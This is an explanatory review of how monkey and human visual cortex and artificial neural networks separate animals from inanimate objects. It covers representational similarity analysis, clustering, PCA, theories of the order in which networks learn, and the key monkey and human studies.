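# Animacy as a first division in brains and in neural networks

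## Background: visual cortex, neural networks and how their representations are compared

Animacy distinguishes animals, including humans, from inanimate things such as tools, fruit and cars. When monkeys, humans and many artificial neural networks are shown the same photographs of objects, their internal responses often separate animals from things before making finer distinctions, such as dogs from horses or cups from hammers. Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008), in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, found this division in the visual cortex of both species using the same 92 pictures. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, compared 37 computer models with the brain data and found that models that recognised objects better also grouped the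 pictures by category more like the cortex does. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026) compared how well brains and networks preserve six properties of pictures. Animacy ranked highest in all five subjects, though the paper does not treat it as uniquely privileged.

A representation of a picture is the pattern of activity that the picture evokes across neurons, points in a brain scan or units of a network. The findings above concern these representations, not what a monkey or a network would answer if asked to name the picture.

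### From the eye to ventral temporal cortex

Signals from the retina pass through a relay in the thalamus to the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the brain. From V1, a chain of areas called the ventral visual stream runs forward along the underside of the brain, through V2 and V4 to inferior temporal cortex (IT). Damage to the later part of this stream can leave a monkey able to see but poor at telling complex objects apart.

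*The Quest for an Integrated Set of Neural Mechanisms Underlying Object Recognition* (Kar and DiCarlo, 2023) gives approximate values for each area in central vision. A neuron's receptive field is the patch of the visual field it responds to, and one degree is about the width of a little finger at arm's length.

| Area | Receptive field | Average delay after the picture appears | What drives the neurons well |
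|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 1 degree | 50 ms | edges and stripes at a particular tilt |
| V2 | 2 degrees | 60 ms | textures |
| V4 | 4 degrees | 70 ms | curves |
| IT | 10 degrees | 90 ms | faces, bodies and other meaningful shapes |

The last column simplifies what the cells respond to. Most of the preferences it lists come from experiments with small sets of specially made images. When tested with large sets of natural photographs, IT neurons show a much more mixed range of preferences.

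DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, describe the stream as a series of re-representations. No later area can contain more information about a picture than the retina sent, so the areas can only change its format. Each possible view of a car, whether near, far, from the left or in shade, produces a different pattern across the cells of the retina, and together these patterns form a curved surface in the space of all possible patterns. A second object has its own surface, and at the retina the two are crumpled together like sheets of paper in one ball. Successive areas flatten the surfaces and pull them apart, until in IT a single downstream neuron could tell the car from other objects by taking a weighted sum of the responses and firing above a threshold. If animals and things are separated in IT but hardly at all in V1, then the processing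 between the two areas has separated them.

The human visual stream is organized similarly, but its parts have different names. Its later part is called ventral temporal cortex, or occipitotemporal cortex when authors include regions further back and to the side. It contains patches that respond most to faces, to written words and to places. *Individual variation in the functional lateralization of human ventral temporal cortex* also describes a broader layout, by animacy and by real-world size, that extends across several areas. DiCarlo and colleagues propose the lateral occipital cortex as a likely counterpart of monkey IT, but call the correspondence "not well-established". Part of their evidence is the match reported in 2008 between the two species' object categories, so it would be circular to use the shared anatomy as evidence for the shared categories.

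### Spikes and blood oxygen

A fine electrode placed beside a neuron picks up its spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons use to signal. The monkey data in the 2008 study came from 674 IT neurons in two animals. The experimenters recorded from one cell at a time while each picture appeared for 105 milliseconds, and averaged the cell's firing rate over a 140-millisecond window starting 71 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Such recordings show precisely when and where a cell fires, but they sample only a tiny fraction of the cells. They also require surgery, so in humans they come almost entirely from patients who have electrodes implanted for medical reasons.

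Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) needs no surgery and covers the whole brain, but it measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. Active tissue receives more oxygenated blood than it uses, so the share of deoxygenated haemoglobin falls and the scanner's signal rises, a few seconds after the neural activity. The smallest volume that a scan measures is a voxel, which contains a million or so brain cells according to Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?* In the human half of the 2008 study, Kriegeskorte and colleagues scanned four people with voxels about two millimetres across and kept the 316 voxels in IT that responded most strongly to pictures. The method's actual resolution is coarser than those voxels suggest, because the signal from a small stimulus spreads over about 3.5 millimetres in V1, according to *What has vision science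 taught us about functional MRI?* (Himmelberg, Gardner and Winawer, 2022).

Blood oxygen, which fMRI measures, is a fairly good proxy for neuronal firing in V1. Himmelberg and colleagues review experiments in which the fMRI signal in human V1 grew in proportion to firing rates in monkey V1 as researchers raised the contrast of a pattern. For human ventral temporal cortex, the direct evidence is newer and comes from very few people. Laurent, Jacques and colleagues (2025), in *A tight relationship between BOLD fMRI activation/deactivation and increase/decrease in single neuron*, recorded from the fusiform gyrus, a fold of that cortex, in two patients with epilepsy. Of the face-selective neurons they recorded, 40 of 45 fired more to faces than to objects in the patient whose electrodes lay where faces raise the fMRI signal, and 95 of 99 fired less in the patient whose electrodes lay where faces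 lower it.

A 2026 review, *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance*, reports that fMRI's blood-oxygen signal follows local field potentials more closely than it follows spikes. These potentials mostly reflect the input to neurons and the processing around them. So when spikes in a monkey and blood oxygen in a human give the same picture of a representation, the agreement holds across two very different kinds of measurement. A disagreement is harder to interpret, because the difference in measurement alone could cause it.

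### Layers and training

An artificial neural network is a program made of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, for example one that turns negative values into zero. A layer is a group of units at the same stage of processing. The first layer takes in the pixels of a picture, and each later layer takes in the output of the one before it. A picture therefore produces a list of numbers in every layer, one per unit, which researchers can treat just like a list of firing rates.

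Many of the networks in this literature are convolutional, which means they apply the same small filter at every position in the picture. Kar and DiCarlo trace the idea to recordings that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel made around 1960 in V1, where neurons with the same preferred tilt occur for every part of the visual field. Scientists who use such a network as a model of the brain assign some of its layers to V1, V2, V4 and IT. Many newer networks are transformers, in which any part of the picture can influence the processing of any other part, but they also consist of layers and are compared with the brain in the same way.

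A new network starts with random weights. Training changes them a little at a time to reduce some measure of error, and the kinds of training differ in what counts as an error.

When a network is trained with labels, people have already named what each photograph shows, and the network makes an error if it gives a different name. Networks trained this way on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, began to approach human accuracy at recognising objects in 2012. The labels mostly name specific things, such as a breed of dog or a type of vehicle, so "animal" need not be among them, although people still chose the categories.

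Self-supervised training uses no labels. In a common version, the program makes two altered copies of one photograph, for example by cropping one and changing the colours of the other, and the network has to give the two copies similar representations while keeping those of different photographs apart. This is closer to an animal's situation, since almost nothing an animal sees comes with a label, as DiCarlo and colleagues point out. They add that the ventral stream seems to use the fact that images close together in time tend to show the same object. The 2014 comparison of 37 models favoured training with labels, but self-supervised networks have done better since. In *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks*, they reproduced the animacy division of human ventral cortex when shown the pictures from the brain experiment.

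Networks that generate images commonly learn by estimating the random noise that a program has added to a picture, so that the program can remove it. Many of these networks also receive a caption with each picture, so human words are again part of the training. Language models learn from text by predicting the next word or piece of a word. They don't need pictures, but their text includes the word "animal" and a great deal of writing about animals. The category could thus reach a network from people through labels, captions or text. For a self-supervised vision network, the main remaining route is the choice of photographs.

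### Comparing two systems through their dissimilarities

Suppose a picture of a dog evokes 674 firing rates in a monkey, 316 voxel responses in a person and 4,096 unit activations in a network layer. These lists have different lengths, so we can't subtract one from another, and there is no true pairing of their entries. Kriegeskorte and colleagues note that even two monkeys have different numbers of neurons, so a neuron-to-neuron correspondence cannot exist within one species, let alone between a cortex and a computer program.

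Representational similarity analysis (RSA) gets round the problem by comparing responses only within each system. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, set out the procedure, which begins by showing both systems the same stimuli and recording the response pattern to each. The next step is to measure, inside each system separately, how different the patterns are for every pair of stimuli. A popular measure is the correlation distance,

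*d*(*x*, *y*) = 1 − *r*(*x*, *y*),

where *x* and *y* are the response patterns to two pictures and *r* is the Pearson correlation between them across neurons, voxels or units. It is 0 when the two patterns rise and fall together perfectly, 1 when they are unrelated and 2 when they are exact opposites. The main alternative is the Euclidean distance,

*d*(*x*, *y*) = √ Σ (*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²,

the straight-line distance between the patterns as points in space. The choice can matter. If one picture evokes exactly the same pattern as another at twice the strength, their correlation distance is 0 and their Euclidean distance is not.

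The results go into a table with one row and one column per picture, the representational dissimilarity matrix, or RDM. Its diagonal is zero and its two halves mirror each other, so 92 pictures give 92 × 91 / 2 = 4,186 separate values. In the last step the researcher correlates the values in one system's matrix with those in the other's. An invented example with four pictures shows the arithmetic:

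| Pair | Brain (1 − *r*) | Rank | Network (Euclidean) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog, horse | 0.2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| cup, hammer | 0.3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| horse, hammer | 0.7 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| dog, hammer | 0.8 | 4 | 11 | 5 |
| dog, cup | 0.9 | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| horse, cup | 1.0 | 6 | 12 | 6 |

The distances are on different scales, but their ranks nearly agree, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Almost all of that correlation arises because, in both systems, the four pairs that mix an animal with a thing are further apart than the two pairs that do not. A high score can therefore reflect little more than a single coarse division, so Kriegeskorte and colleagues also computed the correlation among the animate pictures alone and among the inanimate ones alone.

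The 4,186 values in each matrix are not independent, because each of the 92 pictures appears in 91 pairs. Researchers therefore usually test a correlation between two matrices for significance by shuffling the picture labels of one matrix thousands of times and counting how often the correlation comes out at least as high. An RDM does not record which cells or which patch of cortex produced a distinction, so findings about the layout of the cortex have to come from other analyses.

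### Noise ceilings and probes

A network whose matrix correlates at 0.3 with the brain's may be a poor model or a nearly perfect one, depending on how noisy the brain data are. Comparing the correlation with the noise ceiling distinguishes the two cases. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, define the ceiling as the correlation that the unknown true model would be expected to reach given the noise in the data, and they estimate it from the agreement between people. Correlating each person's matrix with the group average gives an upper bound, which is slightly too high because the average includes that person. Leaving the person out of the average gives a lower bound. If the best model falls short of the ceiling, a better model could explain more. If it reaches a ceiling far below 1, researchers need better data before they can tell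 good models apart.

RSA is easy to confuse with probing. A probe is a simple model, often just a weighted sum with a threshold, that researchers train to read one property from a network's activity. They give it the activity for many pictures, each labelled "animal" or "thing", then test it on new pictures. Neuroscientists do the same with brain data and call it decoding. A successful probe shows that the information is present in a form that is easy to read, but the property may still matter little to the overall arrangement, because two classes can be separable along one minor direction while every large difference between the patterns concerns something else. Kriegeskorte and Kievit give an example from colour vision. Decoders read the colour of a stimulus most accurately from V1, but the distances between response patterns match the similarities people perceive between colours in V4,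 not in V1. A probe that finds animacy in a network is therefore weaker evidence that animacy matters to the overall arrangement than a matrix in which animacy accounts for the largest distances.

### The world or the pictures

The agreement between brains and networks has two possible explanations. Animals may differ from things in so many connected ways that any capable learner will come to separate them. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which claims that a wide range of learning systems arrive at the same high-level concepts, would predict this. Or the systems may agree because people gave them the same pictures. RSA requires identical stimuli, and the 2008 set consisted of isolated objects, roughly half of them animate, so a split between animals and things could easily appear. But the raw images are not enough to explain the split, since early visual cortex received the same 92 pictures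 and barely separates animals from things. In human IT, Kriegeskorte and colleagues found that pairs of one animal and one thing were on average 36 percentile points more dissimilar than pairs of the same kind. In early visual cortex the gap was between 2 and 7 points, depending on how much cortex they included. Silhouettes, colour histograms and a simulated V1 did not produce the category clusters either. It is still unclear whether the later processing that separates animals from things was shaped by the world, by evolution, or by the photographs and labels that people selected for training.

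## What it means for a division to come first

A researcher who reports that animacy comes first in a representation may mean that it is the top split of a cluster tree, that it accounts for more variance than any other distinction, or that the brain or network learned it before any other. For the same set of objects, one of these can be true when another is false.

An invented example with four objects is small enough to check by hand. A cat and a cup are small, and a horse and a van are large. The cat and the horse share three features that the cup and the van lack (say eyes, fur and a heartbeat), and the cup and the van share three that the animals lack. The two small objects share one feature, and the two large objects share another. Each object also has one feature of its own, such as purring for the cat. There are twelve features in all, and each object has five. If we write 1 for a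 feature that is present and 0 for one that is absent, each object becomes a list of twelve numbers, which we can treat like the responses of twelve neurons.

The squared Euclidean distance between two such lists is the number of features on which the objects differ. The cat and the horse differ on two size features and two individual ones, so their squared distance is 4.

| | cat | horse | cup | van |
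|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| horse | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| cup | 8 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| van | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

### The top of a cluster tree

Hierarchical clustering turns a table like this into a tree. The usual procedure starts with each object in its own cluster, joins the two closest clusters, and repeats until only one cluster remains. Here it joins the cat with the horse and the cup with the van, both at a height of 4. The last step joins the two pairs, at a height of 9 if we take the average of the four distances between them, or 8 if we take the smallest. The tree, read from the top down, first separates animals from things and then the members of each pair.

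Once the researcher has chosen a distance and a rule for joining clusters, the algorithm is deterministic and its output is always a tree, as *Nested partitions from hierarchical clustering statistical validation* (2019) points out. The tree therefore always has a top split, even when the objects form a continuum. Suppose four objects differ only in size and lie along a line at 0, 1, 2.1 and 3.1. The algorithm joins the two smaller objects and the two larger ones at a distance of 1, then joins the two pairs at an average distance of 2.1. The top join is 2.1 times as high as the others, whereas the same ratio for the cat, horse, cup and van, in plain rather than squared distances, is 1.5, so a nearly even line can produce a relatively higher top split than two real classes.

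Statisticians have developed tests for this problem. Kimes, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering*, use simulated data to test a tree's splits one after another, while limiting the chance of accepting even one false split. *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution* (2016) describes a test suited to asking whether the objects form a continuum. The test cuts the tree into two clusters and checks whether the objects lie closer to their cluster centres than objects drawn from a single-peaked distribution would. A positive result applies only to the objects in the sample. If an experimenter photographs only obvious animals and obvious things, the gap between the clusters may exist because the sample left out intermediate cases.

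### The direction of largest variance

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the objects spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. The analyst normally centres the data beforehand by subtracting the average pattern, so only differences between objects affect the result.

For the four objects, we can get the result by counting shared features. Each object shares 5 features with itself, 3 with the other member of its animacy class, 1 with the object of the same size in the other class, and 0 with the remaining object. The variance along a distinction is the sum of these counts, with a plus sign for objects on the same side and a minus sign for objects on the other side:

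- animals against things: 5 + 3 − 1 − 0 = 7
- small against large: 5 − 3 + 1 − 0 = 3
- cat and van against horse and cup: 5 − 3 − 1 + 0 = 1

(Strictly, these are sums of squares, but dividing them all by the number of objects would not change their proportions.) The last distinction is the interaction of animacy and size. Animacy accounts for 64% of the total, size for 27% and the interaction for 9%.

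If each animacy class has *a* features and each size class has *b*, the variances are 2*a* + 1, 2*b* + 1 and 1. Changing *a* from 3 to 1 and *b* from 1 to 3, with the same objects, gives size a variance of 7 and animacy a variance of 3. The cluster tree now also divides the objects by size first, because the cat is 4 from the cup and 8 from the horse.

With two features for every class, animacy and size both have a variance of 5, and neither comes first. PCA can then return any mixture of the two, such as an axis from the cat to the van, with the horse and the cup together in the middle. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, describe such mixing in representations of words. They took small trees of concepts from WordNet, a database that links each noun to more general ones, and proved that broad splits have more variance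 than fine ones if words closer together in the tree occur near each other more often. In a tree of organisms, the bird-fish and flower-tree splits had equal strength in theory, so the data could show them in any combination. The animal-plant split was stronger and had its own component. This was the second component, because the data were not centred and the first was nearly the same for every word.

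### What a network learns earliest

To find out which distinction a network learned first, researchers have to follow it through training. In *Semantic Cognition*, Rogers and McClelland (2003) followed a small nonlinear network, based on a design by the psychologist David Rumelhart, as it learned the properties of animals and plants. The network's internal patterns for animals separated from those for plants first, then birds separated from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items separated. This sequence is called progressive differentiation. Rogers and McClelland related it to infants, who in their account grasp broad categories before finer ones. In a later chapter with the same main title, McClelland, Rogers and colleagues compared it with semantic dementia, a disease of the anterior temporal lobes in which patients lose this differentiation.

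The simulations showed the sequence but not which property of the training data produced it. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, derived the sequence from equations for a simpler network. This network has one input unit for each object, a hidden layer and one output unit for each feature. It is linear, meaning that its units only add up weighted inputs. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error between an object's predicted and actual features.

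The derivation uses singular value decomposition to split the table of objects and features into modes. Each mode links a contrast among the objects to a pattern of features, and its singular value measures the strength of the link. In the four-object example, the modes are the average of all four objects and the three distinctions above. The singular values of the distinctions are the square roots of their variances: 2.65 for animacy, 1.73 for size and 1 for the interaction. The average has a singular value of 3.

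Let *s* be the singular value of a mode and *a*(*t*) the strength with which the network expresses it at time *t*. In a network with two layers of weights,

τ d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*),

where τ is a unit of time that depends on the learning rate and the number of examples. The factor *a* on the right is there because a signal has to pass through two weights in succession, and training changes each weight in proportion to the size of the other. While both are tiny, almost nothing happens. As they grow they speed each other up, until *a* approaches *s* and there is no error left to correct. The strength follows an S-shaped curve, and to rise from a small value ε to within ε of *s* it needs a time of about

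*t* ≈ (τ/*s*) ln(*s*/ε).

The logarithm changes little from one mode to another, so the time is roughly inversely proportional to the singular value. In a network with a single layer of weights, the equation is τ d*a*/d*t* = *s* − *a*, so every mode approaches its final strength at the same relative rate and no mode is learned before another. The table gives the time, in units of τ, at which each mode reaches half its final strength from a starting strength of 0.0001.

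| Mode | Singular value | Two layers of weights | One layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| average of all objects | 3 | 1.72 | 0.69 |
| animals against things | 2.65 | 1.92 | 0.69 |
| small against large | 1.73 | 2.82 | 0.69 |
| interaction | 1 | 4.61 | 0.69 |

At time 2.4, the two-layer network has learned 93% of the animacy mode, 19% of the size mode and 1% of the interaction. It can distinguish the cat from the cup but hardly from the horse. It predicts purring at 0.53 for the cat and, mistakenly, 0.43 for the horse, because it has so far linked purring to animals in general. The horse's value later falls to zero. A one-layer network never makes this kind of error. Saxe and colleagues found the same rise and fall in their network's prediction that a salmon can fly, which they compare with young children's belief that worms have bones.

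The hidden layer also changes during training, but there the variance along a mode is proportional to the mode's strength rather than to the square of its strength. At time 2.4, animacy accounts for 88% of the variance between the four objects. By the end of training, its share has fallen to 49%, which is still the largest. How dominant a division looks therefore depends partly on when in training researchers examine the network.

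In this example, animate and inanimate things can each be large or small, whereas Saxe and colleagues mainly studied nested categories. They generated each feature by starting with a random value at the root of a tree and letting it flip with a small probability along every branch, much as traits change in evolution. Objects with a more recent common ancestor then share more features. Broader splits in such data always have larger singular values. If every branch divides into the same number of smaller ones, the time needed to learn a split grows exponentially with its depth in the tree.

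### The assumptions behind the result

The solution assumes that learning is slow and that the initial weights are small, random and similar in size across the two layers. A network that has already learned a lot can learn in a different order. The theory also assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated, so the cat's input is no more similar to the horse's than to the van's. All the similarity is in the features the network has to predict. In photographs, however, two animals may already share colours, textures or outlines. The theory therefore explains how the properties of objects can set the order of learning, but it leaves out the visual resemblance that a network trained on pictures can also use.

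Broad categories do not come first in every hierarchy. If the similarity between the cat and the horse, and between the cup and the van, were −2 instead of 3, and all similarities between animals and things were 0, the strength of animacy would fall to 5 − 2 = 3. Size and the interaction would each rise to 7, and the network would learn to tell the cat from the horse before it learned the category of animals. According to Saxe and colleagues, finer categories gain an advantage over a broad one when the broad category's members have negative similarities to one another. They offer this as a possible reason why people learn names such as "bird" more quickly than "animal" or "robin".

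Small initial weights also matter for comparisons between systems. Saxe and colleagues trained pairs of networks on the same data, starting from different random weights. When the initial weights were small, individual units responded differently in the two networks, but the networks' similarity matrices were nearly identical. When the initial weights were large, both networks still learned the task, but their matrices differed. They suggest that human and monkey IT may match because both brains find nearly optimal solutions to similar tasks, but say their result "by no means proves" this.

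Even under ideal conditions, a distinction may not be the first thing the network learns. In the table above, the average of all the objects comes before animacy. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) describes a phase like this early in training, when the learners' answers reflected how common each response was and depended little on the input. The phase appeared in linear networks, in convolutional networks that classified images of digits, and in people who learned a hierarchical category task over three days. Adding a bias term, an adjustable constant that does not depend on the input, made the phase much stronger in the linear networks.

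### Nonlinear networks

The networks that recognise photographs are nonlinear and have no general exact solution, but learning in stages also occurs in nonlinear networks. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, give a common account for fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks. Training moves from one plateau to the next, and each time the network's solution becomes more complex, meaning that it needs more hidden units. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, worked out the whole course of training for two-layer networks that learn to add numbers as on a clock face. These networks learn the periodic components of the task in decreasing order of strength, which closely parallels the linear result.

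The strength that matters in a nonlinear network may differ from the strength in the whole dataset. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) showed that a network whose units turn negative values into zero behaves like a set of linear pathways, each active for only some inputs. Each pathway's singular values come only from the examples that reach it. If one pathway received only animals, its singular values would reflect differences among animals, not the division between animals and things.

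In some networks the stages disappear. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) analyses deep networks that start from small weights and have a single output. When these networks leave their first plateau, all the components of the target grow together in fixed proportions instead of one by one. The networks in the Saxe theory, by contrast, predict many features at once, so their modes have separate output patterns to grow along.

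In nonlinear networks, too, the distinction learned first can differ from the one with the most variance. In the linear theory, the singular value determines both. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a network on lists of 32 zeros and ones. It had to report one of the digits, which is easy, and whether the sum of four others was odd, which is hard. It learned both tasks perfectly, but in the last layer before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. This was partly because the network had learned the easy feature earlier. When it was trained on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still had more variance despite being learned later.

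This weakens the case for treating variance as a measure of importance, since both features mattered equally to the network's output. The difference in variance also affects representational similarity analysis. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a network trained on both tasks looks very similar to one trained only on the easy task and very different from one trained only on the hard task. If animacy is easy to compute from pictures, it could dominate comparisons between systems in the same way.

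### First among which objects and features

The cluster tree and the variance can give different first divisions, depending on which objects are chosen. Suppose the cat and the horse stay, but 22 things, half of them small and half large, replace the cup and the van, and every object gets its features by the same rules as before. The squared distance between two things is now 2 if they are the same size and 4 if they are not, while the squared distance between an animal and a thing is still 8 or 10. The top split of the tree, at an average of 9, still separates animals from things. But the variance is now 12 along animacy and 13 along size, because size divides the 24 objects in half, while animacy separates only two of them from the rest.

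If a share *p* of the objects are animals, the variance that the animacy features contribute is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when exactly half are animals. About half of the 92 pictures in the 2008 study showed animals, so animacy contributed nearly as much variance as its features allowed. To find out whether animacy outranks size or some other property, an experimenter would also need to balance that property across the pictures and vary it independently of animacy.

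The choice of objects also limits which distinctions can appear. Animacy cannot divide a set of dogs, cats and horses, because all of them are animate. Saxe and colleagues illustrate their theory with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, and Nava and Wyart's example tree contains only organisms. Animals separate from plants first in both sets, but without artifacts such as a cup or a van, neither set can show whether an oak would be grouped with a canary or with a van.

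The choice of features matters in the same way. In the invented example, animacy came first because it had three features per class and size had one. In a brain, the features are the responses of whichever neurons or voxels the experimenters record. If an electrode array is in a patch of cortex full of cells that respond most strongly to faces, the recording contains many near-copies of one feature, and each copy adds to the variance along that feature. Recording from different cells in the same animal, using the same pictures, could put another distinction first.

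## The animate-inanimate division in monkeys, humans and dogs

The choice of cells and pictures can determine which division comes first, so an early study of monkey cortex is useful because it selected so little. In *Object Category Structure in Response Patterns of Neuronal Population*, Kiani, Esteky and colleagues (2007) recorded from 322 cells in one macaque and 352 in another, at evenly spaced sites in anterior IT. They kept every cell they could isolate reliably, whatever it responded to. The monkeys only had to look at a spot in the middle of a screen, for drops of juice, while pictures of isolated objects appeared one after another without a gap. The main analysis used 1,084 pictures, each shown about ten times. Nobody had trained the animals to sort objects into categories, but they had lived in human houses and then in zoos, so they had probably seen many animals and artifacts before.

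### A tree from a thousand pictures

The researchers calculated the correlation distance between the responses to each pair of pictures and ran a clustering algorithm on the distances, without using any information about what the pictures showed. The first branching of the resulting tree separated animate from inanimate objects. On the animate side, faces, hands and bodies formed separate groups. Faces divided into primate and non-primate faces, and primate faces into human and monkey faces. The bodies of humans, birds and four-limbed animals clustered together, while those of fish, reptiles and insects formed another cluster. Each monkey's data alone gave the same first division, and using other rules for joining clusters did not change the basic structure.

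A tree always has a top split, so Kiani and colleagues also measured how well the branches matched human categories. For each category, they calculated the share of its pictures that lay on a branch and the share of the branch's pictures that belonged to the category, then chose the branch with the highest average of the two. The best branch for animate objects contained 94% of the animate pictures, and 90% of the pictures on it were animate, for an average of 0.92. Random groups of the same size scored 0.72. Chance is this high because the whole tree counts as a branch, which contains every animate picture, and a little under half of its pictures are animate.

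The inanimate side had much less structure. The researchers looked there for twelve everyday categories, including furniture, tools, trees and fruit, but only cars had a matching branch. They suggest the other categories matter little to a monkey.

Very few individual cells distinguished animate from inanimate objects. Of the 674 cells, 255 responded more to one category, or to one combination of categories, than to all others. Only six of these were selective for the whole animate class, and none for the whole inanimate class. The division therefore lies in the pattern of responses across many cells. Tuning to complicated shapes does not produce this pattern by itself. Kiani and colleagues built 674 model units, each tuned to a randomly chosen picture from the set and about as selective as the real cells, and the units' responses did not group the pictures by category.

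The responses also differed in many ways besides animacy. A two-dimensional map of the pictures, arranged by how similar the responses to them were, explained only about 35% of the variance, so a division can be at the top of the tree and still leave most of the differences between pictures unexplained.

A third monkey provided some evidence that these distances matter for perception. It saw one picture, then another, and had to release a lever if they were identical. Over 51,806 trials with 44 of the pictures, the monkey more often confused pictures that had evoked similar patterns in the other monkeys' IT. The correlation between neural distance and correct discrimination was 0.44.

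### The same pictures in monkeys and humans

In 2008, Kriegeskorte and colleagues used 92 pictures from this larger set, reanalysed the same monkey recordings and collected new human data. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds while the four volunteers reported colour changes in a small cross at the centre of the screen, a task that drew their attention away from the objects. The researchers chose the 316 voxels using separate scanning runs, and did not select voxels or cells to improve the match between species.

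The set is less varied than its size suggests. *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy* describes the original 96 photographs, of which 48 were animate:

| Animate pictures | Human | Other animals |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 12 | 12 |
| Bodies | 12 | 12 |

The human bodies included separate body parts. The other 48 photographs showed 24 natural and 24 man-made objects. Kriegeskorte and colleagues left out four pictures for which they had too little monkey data. All four must have been inanimate, since *A Representational Similarity Analysis of the Dynamics of Object Processing* used twelve pictures of each animate kind from the remaining 92. The comparison between species therefore used 48 animate and 44 inanimate pictures.

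The two species' cluster trees were very similar. Both split first into animate and inanimate objects, and the animate branch then split into faces and bodies, with a few pictures out of place. Fruit and vegetables fell on the inanimate side, so the division separates animals from everything else, rather than living from non-living things.

The 36-percentile-point gap between mixed and same-class pairs in human IT remained highly significant when the researchers resampled the pictures to estimate how the result would vary with other examples of the same categories. The much smaller gap in early visual cortex was significant for the 224 and the 1,057 most responsive voxels, but not for the top 5,000. A linear decoder could separate the two classes in IT but not in early visual cortex.

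Kriegeskorte and colleagues also tested a model built from fragments of natural photographs, meant to approximate V4 and the rear part of IT. Like the simple image measures, it did not produce the clusters. The researchers acknowledge that such failures cannot rule out an explanation from simpler image features, because the number of possible models is unlimited.

A few specialised patches do not seem to create the whole effect. Kriegeskorte and colleagues excluded two such areas from their analysis, and the results hardly changed. One was the fusiform face area, which responds strongly to almost any face and so makes the patterns for different faces more alike. The other was the parahippocampal place area, which responds most to scenes and buildings. Most of the remaining voxels were in the lateral occipital complex, a larger region that responds to objects of many kinds.

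*Intrinsic Structure of Visual Exemplar and Category Representations in Macaque Brain* used fMRI in awake monkeys, as in the human studies, which removes the difference in measurement between the two species. The animate-inanimate division appeared in IT, especially in its front part, and faces formed a cluster among the animate pictures. Area V4, the amygdala and the prefrontal cortex had either no category structure or a different one.

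### Agreement below the first split

Across all 4,186 pairs of pictures, the monkey and human dissimilarities correlated at 0.49. As in the earlier example with four pictures, a shared split between animals and things could produce most of that correlation. Almost exactly half the pairs (2,112) mix an animal with a thing. If the split explained half the variance in each species' matrix and the rest was unrelated, the overall correlation would be 0.5, but the correlation among pairs of animals, or among pairs of things, would be zero. Kriegeskorte and colleagues found correlations within most of the smaller groups they tested.

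| Pairs included | Correlation between monkey and human IT |
|---|---|
| all pictures | 0.49 |
| two animate pictures | 0.51 |
| two inanimate pictures | 0.20 |
| one of each | 0.19 |
| two human pictures (faces or bodies) | 0.66 |
| two pictures of other animals | 0.35 |
| two faces | 0.31 |
| two bodies | 0.31 |
| two human bodies | 0.53 |
| two animal bodies | 0.12 (not significant) |
| two animal faces | 0.12 (not significant) |
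| two human faces | −0.05 (not significant) |

The correlations within each class show that the species share more than the first division. How much more is harder to say, because shared splits within a class can also raise its correlation. Half the animate pictures are faces and half are bodies, so a shared split between the two could account for much of the 0.51 correlation among animate pictures. The 0.31 among faces could likewise come mostly from a difference between human and animal faces, since neither kind gave a significant correlation alone. The 0.53 among human bodies may partly reflect a split between whole bodies and body parts. The non-significant results are weak evidence that no agreement exists, because each rests on only 12 pictures and 66 pairs.

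The inanimate pictures did not form such clear subgroups, so their correlation of 0.20 is better evidence of finer agreement between the species, though the agreement is modest. Similarities in shape may explain some of it. In humans, the dissimilarities in early visual cortex correlated with those in IT at 0.38, and they also correlated within each class. All the pictures appeared at the same place and size, so two objects with similar outlines would produce similar responses in the early visual areas of either species. If IT keeps some of that similarity, monkeys and humans will agree about the finer differences between photographs even if they share no finer concepts.

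How viewers interpret a picture also seems to matter. The species agreed least on the pictures of an eggplant and the back of a human head, the only two that the volunteers described as ambiguous.

Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013), in *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, compared the same brain data with people's judgments of how similar the pictured objects were. Sixteen people arranged the 96 photographs on a computer screen, putting similar objects close together, with no instructions about which kind of similarity to use. Their arrangements also divided first into animate and inanimate, but they separated humans from other animals, and natural from man-made objects, more strongly than human IT did. Human IT resembled monkey IT more closely than it resembled these judgments, so what the two species share in IT does not fully account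 for how people categorize objects.

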